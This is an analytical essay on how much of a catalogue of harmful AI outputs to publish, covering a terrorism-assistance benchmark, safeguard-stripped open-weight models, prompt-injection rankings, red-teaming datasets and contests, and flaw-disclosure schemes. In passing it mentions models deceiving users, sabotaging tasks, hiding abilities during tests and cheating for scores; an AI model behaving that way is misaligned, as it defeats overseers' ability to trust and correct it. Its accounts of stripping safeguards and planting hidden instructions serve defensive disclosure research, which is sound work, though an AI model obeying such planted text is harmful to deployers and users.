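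According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, a model failed if it gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject or scored below 90 out of 100. Eighty-one models failed, another 51 gave some useful advice, and two, both made by Anthropic, passed provisionally. A journalist could therefore correctly report either that three in five models failed or that all but two helped.

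Only two models passed, partly because the test was long and the standard strict. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, scored 97 out of 100, and Falcon3-7B scored 99, but neither passed. A model that randomly fails one question in a thousand has about a 47% chance of failing at least one of 627 questions. The standard is defensible because one complete answer may be all an attacker needs, but a model near the threshold could get a different result if tested again.

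The October run also tested how a user's stated purpose affected responses. The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026) reports usable responses in just under 2% of cases when the user claimed to be a terrorist, and in 16.9% when the user claimed to be a safety researcher. The pilot had found 17% for an explicit harmful purpose and 42% for research. The group changed both the questions and the models between the two runs, so the drop does not establish that safeguards improved over the summer. Entrevue's *Terrorism* limits the October figure of just under 2% to the leading commercial models, while The National reports it without that restriction.

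All 13 safeguard-stripped models in the October run failed. The stripped version of Llama 3.1 8B scored about 3, compared with 97 for the original. The group also found that stripped copies of new models now appear online in less than three days on average, down from more than 24 days in 2024, according to Infobae. This supports the argument that publishing harmful outputs gives attackers little extra help, because they can usually get a model that won't refuse soon anyway.

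The public saw mostly summary results, with a few questions and fragments of answers. CBS News quoted the upbeat first line of a stripped model's reply to a self-declared terrorist, then gave only the number of points that followed. Infobae treated another reply the same way. The first line is good evidence that the model encourages violent users, and printing it carries almost no risk because the dangerous help is in the points. But readers who have only the first line can't check whether the graders were right to call an answer complete, or whether it gave more than a web search would. Publishing redacted answers, or giving vetted researchers access to the full ones, could partly solve this problem.

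The group's report acknowledges, as CBS News notes, that its scores measure whether a model supplied the requested material, not whether anyone could carry out an attack with it. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists had used the models it tested. It separately lists more than 30 public cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI assisted a real plot or attack, but these cases don't show that the attacks would have failed without AI.

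### What a catalogue adds to a model anyone can run

A catalogue might save an attacker the work of searching for outputs. It would save hardly any with a stripped model, since the model answers nearly everything and the attacker can ask about their own plan in their own words. An ordinary model takes a little longer. At the 16.9% rate, someone who made unrelated requests would need about six, on average, to get one usable reply. A transcript would save much more work if it answered a specific question that the model consistently refuses, since the attacker might otherwise never get an answer.

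Expert grading may be more useful to attackers than the outputs themselves. A model can write wrong instructions as fluently as right ones, and a novice often can't tell them apart. If specialists have read 2,500 responses and marked the accurate ones that go beyond public sources, publishing the grade beside each response could show a novice which instructions to rely on. Publishing only an average grade for each model doesn't reveal this.

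There is some demand for such material. Two analysts quoted in DW's *Could AI help al-Qaida and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) observed supporters of extremist groups sharing prompts and links to chatbot conversations, and working out together how to get the responses they wanted. These supporters already have informal catalogues, so a public one would help them less than it would help someone planning alone.

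A ranking could also show an attacker which model is the most compliant. This adds little for stripped models, because their distributors already advertise them. In late September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 repositories that described their models as uncensored or without safeguards. The ranking of ordinary models is more informative, because an attacker can switch to another model when one refuses, as *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) points out. However, a model that is willing to answer may not know the answer. The stripped version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 3 out of 100, which means that it rarely refuses. The score doesn't measure whether its instructions work. An organised group could also make its own ranking. Adam Hadley, who directs Tech Against Terrorism, told CBS News that the benchmark can be run for $500. The published table probably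 matters most to an attacker who wouldn't spend the money or the time.

Further training on harmful pairs of prompts and outputs can weaken a model's refusals, so a large public collection might help someone produce another stripped model. But anyone who already has a stripped model can generate thousands of examples with it, so a public catalogue would mainly add examples that experts have checked. Defenders can use the same pairs to train filters that recognise dangerous requests. Publishing the prompts also makes the benchmark less reliable, because a developer can train a model to refuse those particular questions. The model's next score would then rise even if it still answered similar requests.

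Finally, a published answer might be the only one available to people who lack the skill to run a model. This objection was stronger a few years ago. *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that people with little technical expertise can readily access the modified versions available online. LBC reports that a self-described Nazi turned one into a chatbot and charged for access, so his customers didn't need to install a model. Even armed groups seem to manage with ordinary products. Infobae reports that the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich interviewed 27 former members of two Boko Haram factions, who described using ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek to design explosives, repair captured weapons and plan attacks.

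That leaves people whom ordinary chatbots refuse and who wouldn't look for a model with its safeguards removed. Nobody knows how many there are. A transcript in a newspaper could reach them without any effort on their part, unlike a file in a model repository. They may also be the least able to use what they read.

### What novices achieved in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested whether access to language models makes inexperienced people more capable. In a randomised laboratory trial in the summer of 2025, they gave 153 novices access to either the internet and language models or the internet alone. Both groups attempted a series of biology tasks that together modelled the process of producing a virus.

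Only 5.2% of people with models (about four people) and 6.6% of those without (about five) completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that isn't statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant either. In cell culture, for example, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore makes a very large effect on such tasks unlikely, but it is compatible with anything from a modest drop in success to more than a doubling.

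The trial and the terrorism benchmark both used the internet as their baseline but reached different conclusions because they measured different things. The benchmark's graders compared texts, and a text can be better organised and more detailed than any search result. In the trial, Hong and colleagues compared people, who still had to keep cells alive and notice when something had gone wrong. Laboratory work depends on practical skill that models and transcripts do not easily supply. Other tasks, such as choosing a target or writing propaganda, need much less of this skill, so the trial's result may not apply to them.

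Terrorism researchers disagree along similar lines. Rueben Dass, of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that AI was unlikely to make an attack more successful, although he expected more attacks to involve it. In the same article, Hadley accepted that a determined person will eventually find most information, but argued that models give speed, ease and thoroughness to people who previously lacked the time or ability.

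The models' age also matters because the novices used mid-2025 systems. With a lag of 4 to 7 months, the best open-weight models of late 2026 should be well ahead of those systems on most tests. There seems to be no comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues also did not test how much a published transcript helps someone who already has a model, which is the relevant question for a catalogue. If access to a whole model made little difference, a fixed set of its outputs would probably make less, unless experts had checked them.

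### An estimate of the added harm

These considerations fit into one rough formula:

added harm = people reached × share who could not have obtained the material otherwise × increase in their chance of success × damage

"People reached" counts only readers who would try to hurt someone, since other readers add nothing to the total. The table covers two publications about the same dangerous subject, and all its numbers are invented.

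| | Summary results | Prompts with outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be attackers reached | 100 | 100 |
| Share who could not have obtained the material otherwise | 2% | 20% |
| Increase in their chance of success | 0.1 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| People hurt in each successful attack | 10 | 10 |
| Added harm | 0.02 people | 2 people |

In this example the full outputs do a hundred times as much harm, because two of the factors are each ten times as large. The publisher can make this comparison without knowing the number of attackers or the damage per attack, which are the same in both columns and are probably the hardest figures to estimate.

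To argue that publication adds little is to claim that the share in the second row is close to zero. If everyone who wants the material can already get it, that share is zero, and so is the product, however bad the attack would be. The objections about skill and expert checking suggest that the share is above zero, at least for full outputs.

The increase in the third row has to apply to the people counted in the second. An experienced chemist might gain a lot from a verified recipe but could have found it elsewhere, so the calculation excludes the chemist. The remaining 20 people are mostly novices. If their chance of success rises by only 0.1 percentage points, as one might guess from the laboratory trial, the harm from full outputs falls from 2 people to 0.2.

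A small increase in the chance of success matters more when the possible damage is enormous. Suppose the outputs concern a pathogen, each success would hurt 100,000 people, and each of the 20 novices gains only a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The expected number of people hurt is then 20, a hundred times the previous figure. This is a reason to withhold details about pathogens even if almost nobody could use them, and it makes a single disclosure rule for every subject a poor idea.

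### What users, deployers and developers gain

This harm must be weighed against the benefits of warning users. Hadley told LBC that families, schools and businesses would pick safer models once they could identify them, and that developers would then respond. The October results could inform that choice. For example, a school could reasonably avoid the 24 models that gave a complete answer to a user who had just announced an intention to cause mass harm.

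The number of people who would switch models is unknown. Continuing the example, suppose 10,000 people choosing a model read the summary results, 5% of them pick a safer one, and each of those choices lowers the chance of one serious injury by 1 in 10,000. Publishing the summary would then spare an expected 0.05 people, more than the 0.02 it would harm, so it is worthwhile on these numbers. Adding the full outputs might make the results more vivid and persuade 6% to switch, which would raise the benefit to 0.06.

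Full outputs would then do more good than the summary alone only if they raised the expected number of people harmed by less than 0.01. Even with the novices' small gain of 0.1 percentage points, this requires that fewer than 3% of would-be attackers depended on the publication for the material. Anyone who argues for publishing the outputs because everything is already available should be able to defend a figure about that low. The limit would be higher if the outputs persuaded many more buyers, or if the possible damage were small.

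Deployers can also take precautions without changing a model. A company that learns its model answers dangerous questions for anyone who claims to be a researcher can add a filter that judges the request itself. To do this, the company needs a general description of the weakness and perhaps a few harmless examples, but not the instructions the model wrote.

Publishing harmful outputs can protect users by putting pressure on developers. The companies that CNN and CCDH tested said they had made changes, but there is less evidence so far that the terrorism benchmark has had this effect. Meta, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Alibaba did not answer WIRED's questions about the October findings, according to Infobae, though Meta told CBS News that Llama 3.1 undergoes safety evaluations and that its policy prohibits harmful uses. Pressure can't change the copies of Llama 3.1 that people already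 have, but it might influence the next model. The group wants developers to test how hard each model's safeguards are to remove before they release it, and to publish the results. Buyers could then compare models on these results as well as on refusals, which would give developers a reason to improve models that lose their safeguards easily.

These benefits do little to stop someone who deliberately uses a model stripped of its safeguards. Hadley told LBC that families can look for the models that refuse almost everything, but that nobody can tell them about the stripped copies. His group treats those copies as a proliferation problem and wants to make them harder to obtain. Hugging Face called the benchmark useful but objected to some of the recommendations.

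The balance of risks and benefits is different for outputs that harm the user. A transcript in which a model tells an anxious patient to stop taking her medicine is of almost no use to an attacker, and it can show other patients what advice to distrust. The main reasons for caution are her privacy and the risk that a vulnerable reader will follow the advice. A publisher can deal with both by changing identifying details and printing a correction beside the advice.

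### Agents that an outsider can misdirect

The safety company Gray Swan runs the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares models on 17 tests, including one of prompt injection. The news site iAfrica, citing TechCrunch, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with testers compromising it 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and that Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did worst, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* puts Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 64.7%.

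Deployers should account for the number of attempts when using these scores. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, 94.3% within 15 attempts would mean that about one attack in six works on Nemotron, and 2.3% would mean about one in 650 on Argon. These conversions are rough, because real attacks vary in quality and attackers learn from their failures. Even Argon, the best model, still needs other protection, because at one in 650, an agent that read 100 hostile pages would have about a 14% chance of obeying at least one.

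Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, argued that people who run an open-weight model on their own machines want to know that it has reasonable safeguards by default. The ranking can help them choose a model or decide to keep a weaker one away from payment details. They still have to look up the hazard that matters for their product. In the tracker, open-weight models were generally more vulnerable to manipulation than closed ones, but in the terrorism benchmark the two groups refused dangerous requests about equally well. Results can also vary between one company's models. Google's Argon had been the hardest model to misdirect, but Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had a rate of 62.8% in a separate test of whether models cheat to get a good score.

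This kind of ranking helps an attacker less than a ranking of which models give dangerous help does, because the deployer chooses the model. The supplier with the almonds can't make the recipe site use Nemotron, and may not know which model it runs. Hidden text is also easy to plant, so the supplier can add it to the page and wait for any vulnerable agent to read it, without consulting a ranking. The ranking becomes more useful to attackers when a deployer advertises its model, or when an attack takes enough work that they want to choose their targets.

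Attackers can use the ranking immediately, though, while a deployer may need months to test and install a replacement model. Publishing the successful attack texts would make that delay more dangerous, since attackers could copy them into web pages and emails. A deployer can switch models or require approval for large orders without seeing the texts, but it needs them, or similar ones, to check whether a new filter works. A tester could supply these privately.

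## How much of a catalogue of harmful outputs should be public?

A publisher can release a catalogue of harmful outputs at any of the four levels of detail and pick a different level for each entry. With an open-weight model, publishing the prompts but withholding the outputs protects people less than with a closed one, because readers can run the prompts themselves.

### What each level lets a reader do

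The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested 17 open models for *The Safety Divide*. It gave each model ten prompts, ten times each, and collected 1,700 responses. It published the prompts, the scores and the scoring formula, but only a few excerpts from the responses.

Overall scores are enough for a school choosing between Microsoft's Phi-4, which got 84 out of 100, and Google's Gemma-3, which got 57. Google couldn't repair much with a single score, but rates for each prompt would show a developer which subject to work on first. Across all the models, 68% of replies about untraceable guns contained harmful content, compared with 14% of replies to a request for Holocaust denial. An attacker would learn little from these rates beyond which subjects most often produce harmful replies.

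Readers can't verify a summary, though, and ADL's scoring formula shows why that matters. It combined how often a model refused, how often its replies contained harmful content, and how often it answered after giving a disclaimer such as "for educational purposes only". A model that refuses everything gets the maximum score. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored 99, partly because it refused nearly every prompt, so ADL left it out of most of the results. Someone who saw only a ranking would have thought it was by far the safest model.

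Publishing the prompts also lets readers judge whether the questions were fair, and lets developers put them to their next models. Readers may disagree with ADL's view that a model should always refuse five of the ten prompts but has more leeway where the user claims to be writing a research report. Attackers gain little from plain questions, which they would have thought of themselves, but a prompt that somebody has carefully worded to get past a model's refusals saves them work.

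Publishing the outputs lets readers check how they were graded. ADL found harmful content partly by searching replies for words such as "kill", "drug" and "racist", although people also reviewed the results. A reply explaining why a claim is racist would also match that search. By this measure, 26% of the replies from GPT-5, a closed model that ADL tested for comparison, were harmful, against none from the older GPT-4o. ADL suggests that GPT-5 refuses less often because OpenAI designed it to give partial answers, and that it often discusses a stereotype within its answer, whereas GPT-4o would open with a warning. The 26% could therefore be mostly reasonable explanations or mostly hate, and readers can't tell which without seeing the replies.

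Outputs also carry most of the danger, and withholding the transcript doesn't always remove it. ADL's account of the replies about guns summarises some of their practical advice, so a reader still gets part of the help. When ADL asked for the addresses of synagogues in a city and the gun shops nearest to them, nearly all the addresses Gemma-3 gave were wrong. A list like that is little use to an attacker, but it can still do harm because a wrong address may be somebody's home.

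ADL didn't report the models' settings or system prompts, and acknowledges that it didn't design the study to be fully reproducible. If Google reran the prompts on Gemma-3 and got half the rate of harmful replies, the two organisations couldn't tell whether different settings were the cause. Publishing the settings would have made it much easier for sceptics to check the results while hardly helping attackers, because an attacker who already has the prompts and the model doesn't need to match the original rate. Reproduction instructions would help attackers more if they included a tool for generating new attacks automatically.

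### What other publishers released

Anthropic went further in August 2022, releasing 38,961 transcripts in which paid workers tried to make the company's research models misbehave, a practice called red teaming (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Most entries included the worker's plan, a rating of how well it succeeded and an automated harm score. Anyone could download the data from GitHub without applying. Anthropic listed the upsetting subjects in a warning and asked people to use the data only for research and to take breaks from reading it.

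Ganguli and colleagues published their reasons for and against releasing their transcripts. Other researchers could use the data to build filters and study attacks, and few could have collected it themselves, since the workers alone had cost at least $60,000 and the whole effort at least ten times that. But somebody could train a deliberately harmful model on the transcripts, as an independent researcher had done two months earlier with posts from an abusive web forum. The transcripts might also reveal weaknesses in systems already in use, and people could pick out the nastiest examples to embarrass the company.

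The last of these reasons is self-interest. Crootof (2019) warned in *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* that an organisation might exaggerate a danger to justify secrecy that benefits it. She was writing about an earlier dispute over whether OpenAI should release a language model, and proposed that organisations state their reasons for others to judge. Ganguli and colleagues stated theirs, and chose to publish despite the risk of bad press. They had consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, who generally favoured release. Even so, the team felt it had decided in a vacuum and would have preferred a neutral forum.

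Their data also show why the outputs are useful to outsiders. Reviewers re-rated 1,000 of the transcripts, and their agreement on whether an attack had succeeded was only 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point rating to yes or no. If people who read the same conversation disagree this much, a published success rate depends heavily on who did the grading. Outsiders could not rerun the tests because Anthropic had not released the models.

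Three widely used benchmarks from 2024 mostly publish prompts and leave each tester to generate the replies. HarmBench, by Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, has 510 harmful requests and software for grading the answers. Some requests test whether a model will recite copyrighted text, and the software compares those answers with digital fingerprints of the text so that the benchmark doesn't have to contain it. StrongREJECT has 313 requests and a grader that scores how useful an answer would be. Souly, Lu and colleagues created it after trying to repeat a published attack with a high reported success rate and getting vague, useless replies. Earlier graders had often counted such replies as successes because the model hadn't refused.

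JailbreakBench, by Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, which test whether a model also refuses harmless requests. It also keeps a public archive of attack prompts that worked, with the models' replies. The archive is public because earlier researchers had withheld such prompts, so nobody could reproduce or compare their results. Chao and colleagues sent the material to leading AI companies before publishing it. This gives the developer of a closed model a chance to respond, but the archive also covers open-weight models, and their developers can't change copies that people have already downloaded.

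| Publication | Size | What it makes public | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADL | 1,700 responses to 10 prompts | Prompts, scores, formula, excerpts | Open web page |
| Ganguli and colleagues | 38,961 transcripts | Prompts with outputs, ratings | Open download with a warning |
| HarmBench | 510 requests | Prompts, grading software | Open download |
| StrongREJECT | 313 requests | Prompts, grading software | Open download |
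| JailbreakBench | 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests | Prompts, grading software, successful attacks with replies | Open download |

### A developer that invited publication

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released its gpt-oss models and offered $500,000 to people who found new safety problems in the smaller one, gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine reported that this model runs on most desktops and laptops with 16 gigabytes of memory, so anyone with a fairly good computer could take part. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI promised to publish a report and an open set of test questions afterwards, based on the findings it had confirmed.

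According to a participant's copy of the rules, *Red‑Teaming Challenge* (Sculley, Marks and Howard, 2025), each team could submit one write-up of its methods and up to five findings by 26 August, each with the prompts, the outputs and a means of reproducing the result. Judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and elsewhere scored each finding from 0 to 10 on its severity, breadth, novelty, reproducibility and method. Ten winners would receive $50,000 each.

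These criteria gave the most points to severe, widespread, new and easily repeated problems, which are also the riskiest to publish. The rules limited the danger in two ways. Participants couldn't retrain the model or alter its weights, which kept out instructions for making a version without safeguards. The suggested topics also mostly concerned misconduct by the model itself, such as deceiving its user, sabotaging a task or hiding its abilities during a test. Transcripts of this kind of behavior help an attacker much less than ones about explosives.

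OpenAI handled a more dangerous subject differently. Its *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* offered $25,000 for the first prompt that got a closed model to answer ten questions about biological and chemical risks. Researchers needed relevant experience and had to apply to take part.

Under the gpt-oss rules, teams kept their findings private only until the deadline, with no embargo for repairs. A problem could therefore stay private for anywhere from three weeks to a few hours, depending on when it was found. A longer wait would have done little for people who had already downloaded the model, but it might have helped users of other models. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account of the closing workshop by a participant, ndurner, reports that one team's finding also worked on o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model.

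Fifteen teams presented their work at that workshop in October. ndurner counted more than 600 submissions, but the copy of the rules lists 207. That copy may date from before the deadline, or ndurner may have counted individual findings. The public could read winning write-ups, some with code, on Kaggle, the website that ran the contest. It isn't clear whether OpenAI ever published the promised report and test questions. Without them, readers have to go through hundreds of submissions to learn which problems the judges confirmed.

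ndurner's own entry is a good argument for full detail. It won an honourable mention, but the author later found that one chart used the wrong baseline, which had reversed the direction of an effect. ndurner, in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, corrected the chart and announced a replication kit with the exact prompts, code and random seeds (the numbers that fix a model's random choices). The results had also varied a lot between inference providers and between runs, and statistical tests had ruled out several effects that looked convincing at first. A reader of summary results would have had no means of catching any of this.

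### Records of real use

Records of real use contain the words of people who wanted help, and sometimes of people who never used a chatbot at all.

LMSYS-Chat-1M (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) contains a million conversations with 25 models, many of them open-weight, from a free public website whose terms allowed the release. The researchers replaced names with placeholders but kept the unsafe conversations, about 5% of the total by an automated count, so that others could study them. Readers must accept a licence before downloading the data. WildChat (Zhao, Ren et al., 2024) contains conversations from people who were given free access to ChatGPT and agreed that researchers could collect and publish what they wrote and the replies. The researchers made the ordinary conversations easy to download but required people to apply, with a reason, for the version that includes the toxic ones.

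Consent was clearest in the Anthropic study. Ganguli and colleagues told workers beforehand that they might publish the transcripts without names, and warned them not to type in personal details. Those workers had been hired to attack a model, whereas a patient who asks a chatbot about her symptoms may have agreed to the terms without thinking about who would read the conversation. If she pastes in an email from her sister, her sister hasn't agreed to anything. In a 2024 study of WildChat, Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues found personal details in 48% of the translation requests they analysed, presumably because people translate letters and documents about themselves and others.

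Removing personal details usually means searching for patterns. Ganguli and colleagues searched for items such as phone numbers, email addresses and birth dates, removed every entry that matched, and acknowledged that some details might remain. They searched for postal addresses by looking for the abbreviation of an American state followed by five digits, which would have missed a British address. Pattern searches also miss sensitive facts. Mireshghallah and colleagues found conversations about sexual preferences and drug use that contained nothing a search for names or numbers would catch.

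People can be identifiable without a name. Suppose a user mentions that she is a nurse, has twins and lives in a particular town of 20,000 people. If one resident in 100 is a nurse and one in 50 of those has twins, about four people fit. WildChat includes a scrambled version of each user's internet address. This helps researchers link one person's conversations, but it also lets a reader combine clues from all of them. In 2006 AOL published about 20 million searches with numbers in place of names, and reporters from the *New York Times* soon identified a woman in Georgia from hers.

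With an open-weight model, a publisher can often avoid releasing real users' conversations. If a real conversation shows the model giving a diabetic patient dangerous advice, a tester can invent a patient with the same condition, ask the same version of the model the question and publish that reply. The publisher can still report the rates from the real conversations in aggregate. This doesn't work if the failure depends on details the tester had to change, in which case a vetted researcher may need to see the original.

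### Holding part of a catalogue back

Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies and universities, has set out several ways to limit the release of research. A publisher can delay until protections are in place, release in stages, announce a fixed release date, or share the work only with people who ask for access. The organisation thinks full openness is the responsible choice in most cases, and that the alternatives mainly make misuse slower and less convenient.

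Redaction removes the dangerous part of an output and leaves the rest, so a reader can still see that the model complied and how long its answer was. It works best when the hidden details are hard to regenerate. If the prompt is printed and an open-weight model answers it every time, anyone who can run the model can easily regenerate them.

Gated access lets outsiders check the grading without showing everyone the material. Partnership on AI points out that it is hard to vet applicants and to enforce conditions on how they use the data. A leak is also permanent. If each person with a copy has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 18% with 20 approved readers and 87% with 200. Small groups are safer, but Crootof notes that closed publication favours large institutions, whose researchers get approval more easily. One compromise is to keep the data on the publisher's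 machines and let approved readers run their analysis there.

Delaying publication, like an embargo, is useful only if somebody will use the time. Setting a fixed release date stops the publisher from putting it off indefinitely. Researchers who wait may worry that others will claim the discovery first, so Partnership on AI suggests that they immediately publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the finished paper, which reveals nothing about the contents but can later prove that the paper existed in that form. A publisher could also release a fingerprint of a withheld catalogue alongside its summary, then use it to show an auditor that nobody had altered the catalogue since.

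Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) advises researchers and institutions on such decisions. It recommends that researchers report more about their work and routinely discuss its possible consequences. Research leaders should review those consequences early and commend people who find problems. Conferences and journals should consider consequences in peer review and set up a separate review for risky papers. These recommendations don't settle how much of a transcript to print. The paper also acknowledges that its advice could have bad effects, such as a false sense of security and less openness in science. Later versions of the author checklist for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, include a more specific question about what safeguards accompany the release of data or models with a high risk of misuse.

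### When models have seen the test

Publishing a test can make it less reliable, even if no attacker uses it. Developers train models on text from the web, so the test can end up in the training data and inflate later scores without anyone intending it.

Some publishers put a marker, a long random string that appears nowhere else, in every file and ask developers to exclude any document containing it from training data. If a model can later complete the string from memory, its developer probably trained on documents that contained it. BIG-bench, a large set of tests from 2022, included such a marker, but OpenAI reported in 2023 that parts of BIG-bench had got into GPT-4's training data by mistake, and left the test out of its results. A marker also doesn't help developers filter out a news article that quotes the questions without it. And because the string is unique, anyone looking for the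 files can search for it.

Keeping part of the test set private is a stronger protection. Suppose a tester has 140 requests for help with fraud and theft and publishes 70 of them, chosen at random so that the two halves are similar. A year later, a new model refuses 67 of the published requests (96%) and 56 of the private ones (80%). Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide, so the developer has probably trained on the published half, deliberately or not, and 80% is the better estimate of how often the model refuses such requests.

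Open weights make it easier to keep test questions private, because testers can run the model on their own computers and the questions never leave them. Testing a closed model requires sending the questions to its developer's machines, where they may stay in the logs. But when questions are private, the public has to trust that they are sensible and that somebody graded the answers properly. Publishing each year's private questions after replacing them would let readers check the old results without spoiling the new test.

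### Sorting a catalogue of 1,000 entries

These considerations suggest different answers for different entries. Suppose a tester has collected 1,000 harmful outputs from the fictional open-weight model Larch 2, this time used as a general assistant. The counts are invented, and the catalogue excludes anything illegal to possess.

| Kind of output | Entries | Worst likely harm | What the public gets | What the tester holds back |
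|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude or biased replies | 420 | Offence, unfair treatment | Full reproduction instructions | Nothing |
| Bad medical or financial advice | 180 | Injury or loss to the user | Full reproduction instructions, with corrections | Nothing |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 60 | Death of the user | Prompts with redacted outputs | Methods and quantities |
| Obeying instructions hidden in web pages | 120 | Theft from the deployer or its customers | Summary results, then everything after 90 days | Attack texts, which deployers can request |
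| Help with fraud and theft | 140 | Loss to several victims | 70 prompts | 70 prompts for a private test, and all outputs |
| Help with weapons that could kill many people | 50 | Mass death | Summary results | All else, except from vetted specialists |
| Private details of real people | 30 | Harassment | Summary results, with invented substitutes | The originals |

The first two groups make up 600 entries, and publishing them in full gives an attacker almost no help. The tester should still read the biased replies before publishing them. If a few dozen are polished enough to serve as propaganda, publishing one or two of them would be enough to show the problem.

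For hidden instructions, the 90-day delay gives deployers time to test a filter against the attack texts before attackers can copy them. How much to publish is less clear for help with fraud. Most of it is easy to find elsewhere, so printing the outputs would probably do little harm but also little good. Half of the prompts are enough to show readers what the tester asked.

Crootof's factors support secrecy most strongly for the 50 weapons entries, because the harm could be very large, permanent and impossible to remedy. Withholding them prevents the public from checking the grades. The tester could give a random 20 to two outside specialists, publish how often they agreed with the original grades, and publish a cryptographic hash of the whole file. If the specialists disagreed with five of the 20 grades, readers would know to treat the summary with caution.

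A tester who applied the strictest of these rules to the whole catalogue would hide the details of 950 other entries along with those of the 50 weapons entries. Sorting the entries has its own risk, because a reviewer may put a dangerous entry in the wrong group. A reviewer who misses 4% of the weapons entries would let two of the 50 through. A second reviewer with the same error rate would cut the expected number to 0.08 if their mistakes were independent, but both will tend to miss the same subtle cases. The low agreement among Anthropic's reviewers suggests that such cases are common.

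Nobody can take back a published entry, so the tester should put doubtful entries in the stricter group at first. Partnership on AI suggests announcing a date for reconsidering the decision. A year later, newer models may give better answers to the same questions about fraud. Withholding Larch 2's old replies would then protect nobody, and the tester could release them.

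## Who should be told before publication, and who can act on a finding?

A tester who withholds part of a catalogue must decide who should see that part privately, and how long before everyone else. For an open-weight model, this means writing to several organisations, some of which are hard to find.

### Proposals for reporting flaws in AI

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) adapts coordinated disclosure from software security to machine learning. A software maker and an outside researcher are more likely to disagree about whether an offensive joke is a problem than about whether a stolen password is. The proposal therefore extends the model card, the document in which a developer describes what a model is for and how well it works, to give outsiders something definite to test the model against. The range of reportable problems could grow over time, software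 would check the reporter's evidence automatically, and an independent panel would settle disputes.

Suppose Larch 2's card claims that the model follows a deployer's dietary instructions in at least 98% of replies. The tester who found 12 failures in 200 replies has measured 94%. The developer may still argue about the coconut, but it chose the 98% figure itself. If it loses the argument, it can't recall the weights, but it can correct the card the same day, and anyone who reads the card before choosing a model will then see the lower figure.

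A developer could protect itself by promising very little in its model card, since nobody can contradict a card that makes no claims. Expecting the card to cover more as the model's uses grow would partly solve this. For example, if dozens of recipe sites adopt Larch 2, a reporter can argue that its card should cover recipes.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre et al., March 2025), written by a larger group that included security researchers and lawyers, made three further proposals. Researchers would use a standard report and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers would accept reports about a wide range of flaws and offer a safe harbour to people who test in good faith. A shared system would send each report to every organisation that the flaw might affect.

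The third proposal matters most for open weights. Someone who finds a weakness in Llama, Gemini and Claude currently has to report it to three companies, each with its own rules, and none of them has much reason to tell the people who run their own copies of Llama.

### A trial with hackers and an open model

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger et al., 2024) describes an exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2024, in which 495 people looked for flaws in the model OLMo. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training data and code along with its weights. A panel from OLMo's own safety programme judged the reports and paid participants who showed that the public documentation needed to change because it was unclear or incomplete about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards.

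This standard is stricter than requiring only a shocking output. If the documentation already warns that OLMo gives unreliable medical advice, people learn nothing new from one more bad answer. The standard also suits open weights, because the developer can always improve the model's description. But a better description protects only the people who read it, and it doesn't stop a user who wants the harmful output.

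The choice of judges is also open to question, because the people who work on a model's safety know its documentation best but have an interest in how many faults appear in the public record. Cattell and colleagues had proposed an independent panel for such disputes.

McGregor and colleagues drew lessons mainly about the reporting process, the documents it produces and the staff it needs. If one in five of about 500 participants at a weekend event files a report, and a judge needs half an hour to rerun and assess each one, the event creates about 50 hours of work. A large company can spare the staff for this, but a small group that publishes weights as a side project probably can't.

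Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that red teaming is merely a performance unless the organisation has a process for tracking each finding, ranking it by risk, fixing it, and checking that the fix hasn't caused a new problem.

### One form for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, presented in June 2026, to put the earlier proposals into practice. Of the twelve existing systems they surveyed, only three let people report anonymously, while nine allow public disclosure and eight coordinate with other organisations. OpenAI's security form has 7 fields, compared with 53 on the form from MITRE, an American research organisation.

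Anonymity may be especially valuable to people who test open-weight models. Someone who downloads a model and tests it at home is unknown to the developer and gives up that privacy by filing a report, whereas a closed model's developer can already connect the tests to an account.

Four of the twelve forms belong to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and are only for reports about those companies' own systems. The other eight are for reports about any system, so someone who finds a flaw in GLM-5.3 would have to start with organisations that can't change the model. Only two of the twelve forms include a question about whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to. Recipients told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to decide which reports are urgent.

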